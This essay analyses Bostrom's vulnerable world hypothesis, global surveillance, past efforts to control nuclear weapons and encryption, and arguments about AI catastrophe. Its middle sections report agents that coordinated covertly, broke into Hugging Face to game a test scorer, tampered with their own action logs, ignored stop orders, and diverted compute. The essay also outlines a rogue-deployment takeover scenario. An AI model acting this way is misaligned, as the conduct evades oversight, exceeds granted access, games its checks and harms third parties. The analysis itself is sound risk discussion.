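Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to illustrate what very intensive policing might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In this scenario, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the video and sound as they arrive. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" checks the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may remove the tag only where other sensors can watch them. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways a government might use such a system.

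He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could monitor everyone for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. In 2019, when he published the paper, this was true only if GDP was measured at purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. Monitoring about 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion, or about 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power (about $135 trillion) and 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). By 2025 the population was about 8.2 billion, and the system would have cost less than 1 per cent by either measure: 0.55 per cent of GDP at purchasing power (roughly $207 trillion) and 0.98 per cent at market rates (roughly $117 trillion).

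Market rates are a better guide to the price of cameras and chips, while purchasing power is a better guide to the officers' wages. But the $140 is hypothetical, and Bostrom does not break it down. If one officer had to be on duty for every 1,000 people, round-the-clock cover would take about five employees. Spending the whole budget on wages would allow $28,000 per employee and leave nothing for tags, data or police. With one officer for every 100,000 people, the same wages would cost only $1.40 per person, but AI would have to make nearly all the decisions.

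Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, a system that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would miss eight. If they had a germ that could kill billions, missing even one would be catastrophic. The system would also flag innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, which would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

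Bostrom suggests that the Panopticon could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. But his argument from black balls supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* warns that once the equipment exists, governments will be tempted to use it for more and more purposes, including suppressing peaceful protest. The savings that make the system look affordable would encourage this expansion.

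### A reason, not a verdict

Bostrom offers a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other reasons can outweigh, though critics often treat the Panopticon as a recommendation. In his view, the reason gains weight roughly in step with the chance that his hypothesis is correct, so someone who thinks that chance twice as high should give the reason about twice the weight. He lists some drawbacks, including despotism and conformity, but does not weigh them or judge the overall balance. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks" at a TED conference.

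Several readers accused the essayist of attacking a proposal that Bostrom had never made. The essayist pointed to the policy summary at the top of Bostrom's paper, where Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with easy-nukes inventions would need real-time surveillance of the whole world. But Bostrom does not claim there that the capacity would be worth the drawbacks.

Deciding whether surveillance and global governance are worthwhile also requires estimating the chance that they would lead to permanent tyranny. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a black ball will devastate civilisation by default, and that these powers would prevent half of those disasters, reducing the risk by ten percentage points. If the powers also carried a 10 per cent chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the devastation, there would be no net benefit.

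### Would narrower measures be enough?

The forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* points out that the case for surveillance depends on surveillance being the best way to reduce the risk. The alternatives it lists include monitoring who buys dangerous materials, restricting some publications, and screening people who work with dangerous knowledge as intelligence agencies screen applicants. Governments could also negotiate with groups that threaten mass destruction to get something else, though not with a cult that wants the world to end. The post favours several overlapping defences, so that one failure does not leave everyone exposed.

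Bostrom recommends some of the same measures as a sensible start, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master practical skills that written instructions do not convey. Each of these steps gives governments a chance to intervene.

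The history of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo supports them on past technology. Aum had money and trained scientists, and tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, but is not known to have killed anyone with either. It killed 13 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. But a black ball would be an invention that removed the obstacles that stopped Aum's biologists.

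One of the essay's critics argued that this settles the matter in Bostrom's favour. If masks, vaccines or controls on laboratories would stop a technology from devastating civilisation, it is not a black ball. The essayist replied that surveillance is then necessary only because the definition has ruled out everything else. Both are right about the logic, so the definition cannot establish whether such a technology exists. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that protective technology may not be enough, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to defend against. That is a good reason not to rely on protective technology alone, but surveillance would also have to work every time.

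### Could governments wait until they see the threat?

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to respond after a dangerous discovery. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. A surveillance system would take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days of warning. International agreement can be slower still, since decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. He therefore suggests that governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, though he admits that this would make "turnkey totalitarianism" possible.

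Governments have sometimes acted quickly enough without a general system of surveillance and world government. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 states agreed to cut production under the Montreal Protocol, which Bostrom counts as a success. Thirteen years was fast enough because the damage built up slowly. In early 2020, within about three months of a new coronavirus being identified, governments told roughly half the world's population to stay at home. They could impose drastic controls at short notice, but by then the virus had spread around the world.

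Advance preparation would therefore be most valuable against a sudden, easy weapon. Building a surveillance system in advance would save years, but the system could not protect anyone until its operators knew what to look for. Before anyone discovered the easy bomb, a person with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery would have looked like someone mending a lamp. After the discovery, officials would have to program the software to recognise the design, and everyone who worked on the program would learn something about how to build the bomb.

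### Who would police the state?

Preventive policing gives a state power over its people but does not restrain the state itself. Bostrom recognises this and notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the states' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. In a footnote, he also describes a possible vulnerability in which rulers kill much of their own population because AI police have made revolt impossible and robots have replaced the workers.

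The essayist goes further and argues that a world surveillance state would probably increase the danger. States caused the events that have come closest to Bostrom's threshold, such as the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's people. A world state would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to protect its own authority, so it would keep some of the technologies it was supposed to control. It also might not use its power well. Governments could end subsidies for fossil fuels and harmful farming at any time, but many keep them because the beneficiaries are well organised.

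A commenter answered that strong controls could be limited to particular activities and last only while the danger was high. The essayist asked how anyone would reliably take the powers back. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" as a safeguard, under which several independent bodies must consent before the system can operate, and officials see only the information they need. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors whose memories are wiped. These measures might stop a corrupt officer, but would do much less against a government that controlled all the supposedly independent bodies.

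### Three attempts at control

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed something close to the global governance Bostrom has in mind. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous stages of nuclear work, beginning with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

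The Soviet Union wanted nuclear weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before controls were introduced. It was already working on its own bomb, and inspectors would have seen much of a very closed country. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. Bostrom notes that most of the Manhattan Project's scientists favoured such proposals but had little influence by then. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

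The Baruch Plan failed because each government would have had to give up an advantage before it knew whether the proposed authority would work, even though both might have been safer under one that did. Bostrom calls the solution to the problem of a safe first strike "trivial" once effective global governance exists, but in 1946 the difficult part was creating that governance.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required much less. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament. The other members agreed not to build any, accepted inspections and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Nobody can know how many would have them without the treaty, but South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991.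 India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the partial success of nuclear nonproliferation to the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that is very hard to get around. Even so, enforcement took decades of diplomacy, continuous spending and sometimes military force. It also helped that Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear states, and that countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. The arrangement did not need a world government or cameras on private citizens. But it would be useless against a bomb made from glass and batteries, because inspectors would have no scarce material to track.

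The American government had no such material to control when it tried to restrict encryption. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, fearing that criminals and foreign powers would communicate in secret. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government held copies of the keys. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad over the internet, and investigators pursued a criminal case against him for three years before dropping it without charges in 1996. Supporters printed the program's source code as a book, which they could legally export, and protesters wore encryption code on T-shirts.

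The restrictions led companies to sell weaker versions of their software abroad, and in 1995 a student in France broke the encryption in one of them in eight days. But businesses needed strong encryption for online trade, foreign programmers could write their own, and a federal court ruled in 1996 that source code was a form of speech. The government removed most of the export restrictions in 2000. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that encryption then became the foundation of online banking and commerce.

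Encryption was much harder to contain than uranium because anyone could easily copy it and millions of people had a legitimate use for it. But it was far less dangerous than a nuclear weapon, so the government could accept the consequences of giving in. The episode is good evidence that software is hard to contain, but weak evidence of how far a government would go to suppress a program that could destroy a city.

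## Is AI a technology that could cause a catastrophe?

The American government could safely give up trying to control encryption. Whether governments could safely do the same with AI depends on how much harm AI could do. People who worry about an AI catastrophe mostly fear misuse or loss of control. Misuse resembles Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, because the danger comes from the few people who want mass destruction. Loss of control is more like his physics accident scenario, except that many experts already suspect the danger.

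### The argument from loss of control

The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems will become capable enough to outmanoeuvre the people who run them.
2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend.
3. Tests will not reveal this in time.
4. The systems will gain power, for instance over computers, money, companies or weapons.
5. When people notice, they will be unable to correct or stop the systems.

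All five premises have to hold, so a critic needs to refute only one. If each premise has an 80 per cent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is 3 per cent. People who differ only moderately about each premise can therefore disagree widely about the conclusion.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave a recent version of the argument shortly after helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) describes a scenario in which agents working inside an AI company set up a rogue deployment, meaning that they keep running on the company's computers without its knowledge. They weaken the security and monitoring that might expose them, and draw newer and more capable models into the group. Meanwhile the company hands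 more of its work to AI, until the hidden group in effect runs the company and designs its future models. If governments and armed forces depend on those models by then, the group could seize military power.

Cotra wrote in August 2026 that agents would probably be able to set up such a deployment within six months. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover in that time, and she expanded the post to explain the later steps, which she calls plausible. Her route relies on companies continuing to give their models more work and more access, which they have good commercial reasons to do, and it doesn't require an exotic weapon.

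### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and moved through the company's internal systems. They were mainly looking for clues about the program that scored their tests, so that they could fool it into passing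 them.

The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they said that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted. They took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unedited transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described criticism of the narrow remit, and of OpenAI for not stopping the test after it discovered the message board.

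Later that month the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, in 10 of 122 runs. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute tested versions of both models that were not on sale.

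Ten runs in 122 is about 8 per cent, but that figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. It had also deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they were not allowed to do there. The institute advised interpreting the incident "with caution and nuance".

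Anthropic had a similar problem with its model Claude. Claude was told in a hacking exercise that there was no internet access, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, counts the incidents at all three organisations as signs of a loss-of-control risk. The paper argues that Claude and OpenAI's agents both continued towards a goal after their own reasoning had identified a problem.

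Cotra was more alarmed. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent that edited a test to pass it. Compared with that, she wrote, the Hugging Face attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She presented this as an impression, and nobody can measure that distance. But she identified changes in the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how long their projects lasted and how far they went to cover their tracks.

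Dan Shipper, the head of the media company Every, thinks talk of rogue agents misses the point. His *Agents Find a Way* (2026) stresses that OpenAI was running an unusually persistent model without its cybersecurity safeguards. A reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not simply used computers with no internet connection. Others suspected a publicity motive. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that OpenAI had turned the crisis into a demonstration of its product, though it did not accuse the company of staging the attack. The commentary borrowed the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that also advertise the thing they warn about.

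Shipper's explanation is probably right about the causes, and OpenAI could fix several of them easily. But a catastrophist can accept all of this, because the argument from loss of control depends on companies continuing to make mistakes of this kind as their models become more capable, not on malice.

### Are people with AI a match for AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object to the idea that it will therefore surpass people as far as people surpass other animals. They argue that the important property is power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI another of those tools. They therefore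 think an AI system should be compared with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the system is more intelligent than those people.

A critic of the superintelligence argument, writing in the magazine Persuasion, goes further and calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty. This weakens the argument less than it appears to, because a model that is good at breaking into servers can do so without scoring highly on a general scale of intelligence.

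Comparing AI with people who use AI is also useful only while the people contribute something. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess a person working with a machine can hardly do better than accept its moves. They think there are few such tasks, because great speed seldom matters outside games. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools and keep control of the overall system.

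They make two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They reason that chance limits performance at both tasks and that people are already close to that limit. The persuasion prediction matters more for loss of control, because a system that could talk its overseers into anything would be very hard to contain.

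### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional fundraisers by 5.9 points.

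Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

These experiments changed people's opinions without requiring them to give anything up. The fourth came closer to the prediction because it involved money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

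That is a threefold advantage over trained people, but it does not meet the terms of the prediction, because giving a few pence to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay had already objected to an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, on the grounds that people often give to charity of their own accord. The effects also faded. In a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. There was no detectable effect on a new donation.

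The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well than the prediction, because skilled people were not close to the limit of persuasion by text and speed mattered a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they had left open how much to allow for people's limited patience, and that the slowed-down AI only matched the coached debaters. But an AI system trying to persuade its overseer would run at full speed unless someone thought to slow it down.

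A proper test would have people risk something they care about, such as their savings or their job, and researchers could hardly arrange that ethically. Fraudsters persuade people to hand over their savings every day, so it would be more informative to compare AI with an experienced fraudster. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones and that both were about equally persuasive, which would help a fraudster.

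### Forecasting

The forecasting website Metaculus holds a seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, in which entrants estimate the probability of future events. An AI system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system has since won a cup.

A win is a serious result, but the cup differs from the prediction in several ways. Its questions range well beyond geopolitics. Anyone can enter, trained or not, and people mostly compete as individuals, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were most confident about teams. Luck also plays a part. An average entrant in a field of 500 would have about a 1 in 500 chance of winning, so the winning system was very probably better than average. But if 20 entrants were equally good and well ahead of the rest, each would have about a 1 in 20 chance of winning.

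The victory therefore puts AI among the best individual forecasters, but doesn't show that it is meaningfully better than they are. Repeated wins on geopolitical questions against trained teams using ordinary software would refute the prediction. AI has matched the best individuals so soon that the prediction already has little margin for error.

### Would anyone notice the wrong aims?

In the best-known story about misaligned AI, someone tells a system to make as many paperclips as possible. The system works out that controlling the world's resources would help, and eventually uses up those people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the instruction literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give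 a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system with no common sense would fail long before it ran a factory.

This is a good answer to the paperclip story. It is weaker against a system that behaves well while people are checking and stops doing so once it has enough power, a problem researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an important engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add defences that don't depend on the model's honesty. The *Persuasion* critic adds that people can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works.

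Both sides can find support in the Hugging Face attack. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. But the agents were open about all this in their written reasoning, which is how the investigators could tell what they were doing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The agents were trying to deceive the automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people.

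But people would have relied on the same records. Cotra writes that the team discovered the tampering only on its second-to-last day, and that more extensive tampering might have been harder to find. The AI Security Institute's report on its own incident also mentions "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", according to Scientific American. Even if deception is an engineering problem, a company in a hurry may not do the work needed to solve it.

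The attack is also evidence about where unintended aims come from. The *Persuasion* critic rejects the idea that AI systems will develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. Nothing in the transcripts suggests hostility to humanity, and most of what the agents did served the ordinary goal of passing a test. Yet some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which Wijk and colleagues attribute partly to a general tendency to help their peers. OpenAI had never asked the agents to help one another, and had intended them to have no peers.

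### From capability to power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the weakest step in the argument is the one from capability to power. Catastrophists tend to assume that a very capable system will become powerful, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop it from becoming powerful in the first place. They are confident this can be done because, as they argued about the robot, systems must earn access to consequential tasks.

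In July, the agents got into Hugging Face without having earned access, using login details that someone had left exposed on the internet. They did this during a test, before anyone had decided what work to trust them with. A September post in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter acknowledged this gap in the 2025 essay.

The agents gained far less than the power to threaten a civilisation. In Cotra's scenario, AI reaches that level of power because companies hand over their work to it. Narayanan doubts that they will hand over the parts that matter. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, he said that AI now writes most code but has not made software engineers obsolete, because people still decide what to build, check it and answer for the result. His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked whether new companies designed around AI might replace some of that human judgment within three, five or ten years.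 If they did, and outcompeted the others, human judgment would offer less protection than Narayanan expects. Narayanan and Kapoor also explicitly left military AI out of their essay, so it does not address the last step of Cotra's scenario, in which armed forces have come to depend on the systems.

Critics sometimes dismiss such scenarios by saying that an AI could take over only by magic. The Astral Codex Ten post *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to the word, noting that sceptics once said AI would become dangerous only if someone could magically find billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which companies then found by ordinary means. This is a fair warning against treating an unexplained step as impossible, but it isn't evidence that the step will happen.

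### Could people still stop it?

So far people have kept the advantage over AI agents. The AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had been active since 25 July and the institute didn't notice until the 28th. At Hugging Face, the attack lost momentum on 12 July. By then many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and the break-in had produced little of use to them. The agents depended on computers that OpenAI controlled, and an agent stops when its run does. A rogue deployment would remove that limit, which is why Cotra treats it as the decisive step.

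Smaller cases show that an agent can ignore an instruction without any plan to escape. A March commentary in Fortune (2026) describes an agent that deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, while she repeatedly told it to stop. Within weeks of that incident, another agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, and a Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The commentary concludes that rogue AI is no longer hypothetical. That is true of agents that disobey, but people could still switch off all three of these.

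Narayanan and Kapoor favour methods of control from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each AI system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and building in circuit breakers that halt it automatically. They prefer these to having people approve every action an AI takes, because the approvals would soon become a formality. Stricter limits on access might well have prevented the July attack. These methods work best when many separate organisations run many separate systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that a company whose agent controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic loss of data before it went out of business, and they see this as a reason to avoid such concentration.

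### Is the risk speculative?

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, meaning that research could show the risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a path that would either hit or miss, and the 2 per cent reflected the astronomers' ignorance of that path, which further measurements resolved. If an analyst gives a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, most of the uncertainty is about decisions that nobody has made yet, so measurements can't resolve it.

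A speculative risk is not necessarily a small one. Astronomers found more telescope time for a risk of two per cent. Calling a risk speculative implies that it is worth researching, and most catastrophists would agree that it is.

The comparison with an asteroid fits AI only in part. Researchers might find that a certain way of training models produces systems that seek power, much as astronomers can find where an asteroid is heading. But people decide whether to train a model that way, and in that respect the risk resembles nuclear war. AI researchers also have no agreed measurement that would show the risk to be zero, whereas astronomers knew exactly what would rule out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4.

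The most informative evidence about an AI takeover might also come too late to act on. Astronomers could track the asteroid YR4 years before it was due, but the equivalent evidence for a takeover would come from observing systems already able to attempt one. Cotra fears that future agents will hide their activity better and that the July attack may be the last clear warning.

The incidents of 2026 provide some early data. It is no longer reasonable to doubt that hundreds of persistent agents with their safeguards off would organise themselves against their instructions and tamper with the evidence. Whether such agents could hold on to power against people trying to stop them is as uncertain as before, because none of the agents tried to.

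### Misuse and the biology trial

The argument from misuse needs fewer assumptions, because the model only has to do what its user asks. Some people want to kill on a large scale, and most of them lack the skill. If AI supplies the skill, more of them will be able to try. Cyberattacks are one worry, but the fear of mass death centres on biology, because a virus can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it.

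Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, and a determined attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. They compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Their argument is about where to put the defences and doesn't address how much AI helps an attacker.

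Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested that in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes.

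Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain the difference. Participants with AI did better on some measures. For example, 69 per cent of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that too. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

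The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that tests on a screen exaggerate what AI does in the world. Models that outscored experts on written biology questions gave beginners wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the sequence of tasks. But more than half of the people with only the internet taught themselves to grow cells, which was supposed to require hands-on teaching. This counts against the idea that practical skill is a dependable barrier.

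So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the other group. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

The models are also out of date, so a null result from 2025 offers little reassurance about the models of late 2026. Participants mostly used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only about two weeks before the study ended. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, one of the tasks on which the 2025 models gave beginners poor help. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

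Other features of the trial made the participants' work easier than an attacker's. They had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to obtain the materials, and were given simplified versions of some tasks. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests. But the participants were beginners with four hours of training in using AI. Someone who already knows biology can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, so AI may help a moderately skilled attacker more than it helped these beginners.

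Taken at face value, an effect of this size would not make biology one of Bostrom's black balls. In the earlier illustration, 80 of the 8,000 would-be attackers were able to try. If AI made 1.4 times as many able to try, there would be 112, or about 210 at the top of the trial's range. Either number would mean more attacks, but the illustration's most dangerous case, in which all 8,000 can try, would require a hundredfold increase, far above the trial's range.

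## How could control of AI be centralised, and could it be enforced?

Many people want governments to act on AI before anyone knows whether it could devastate a civilisation. The least restrictive proposals would have an outsider examine a model before its release. The most restrictive would have the United States and China stop the training of larger models everywhere, possibly for decades.

In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest comparing such proposals by three features of an extraordinary intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal processes of government, such as by an emergency declaration. An intervention can be extraordinary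 without all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. Precaution also needs more justification when a less restrictive measure would deal with the same risk.

A case from 2026 shows how the marks apply. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had decided that it had similar capabilities. The first mark is present because officials acted on what the models could do. The second is present because the burden fell on two companies and their customers. The third is only partly present, because the government relied on existing export law but no federal statute gives it a general power to approve AI models.

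### Audits and tests before release

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government test their models. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that officials measure a submitted model's hacking abilities with a classified test. If the model scores above a threshold, the government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer's other trusted partners do. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Officials also help choose those partners, and the order gives no criteria for the choice. An analyst quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* feared that an administration could use this against companies it disliked. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause stating that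 the order must not be read as authorising compulsory licences.

The accord that six companies signed with Trump in September also leaves the companies in charge. Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to CNA, the companies are to announce by the end of December how they will check that their models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January. If an auditor hired by a company finds a problem, the company still decides what to do about it. Nat Purser, whose institute wants audits to be compulsory, told the Associated Press that models are becoming harder to oversee as they become more powerful.

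The two leading American developers have asked for binding rules. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed, but only over those four dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism. The same month, OpenAI called for compulsory tests by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and for independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that such rules would also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can afford the reviews and cheap Chinese models might have to leave the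 American market.

### Licences

Amodei's proposal is already close to licensing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in which a developer may not release a model until officials approve it. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the act with two other bills before Congress and say it would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

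Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest proposal. The draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before the companies used them internally. Such early testing matters for loss of control because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight, so it could forbid fully automated AI research. But most of the provisions would take effect only after 18 months, and a frontier model seldom stays at the frontier that long.

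In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that licensing suits AI, because the best safety methods can change every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They would have the government test safeguards, because much knowledge of weapons of mass destruction is secret, and would presume developers partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. Liability lets developers choose their own safeguards, but it can't deter a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway after a catastrophe.

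### Limits on open-weight models

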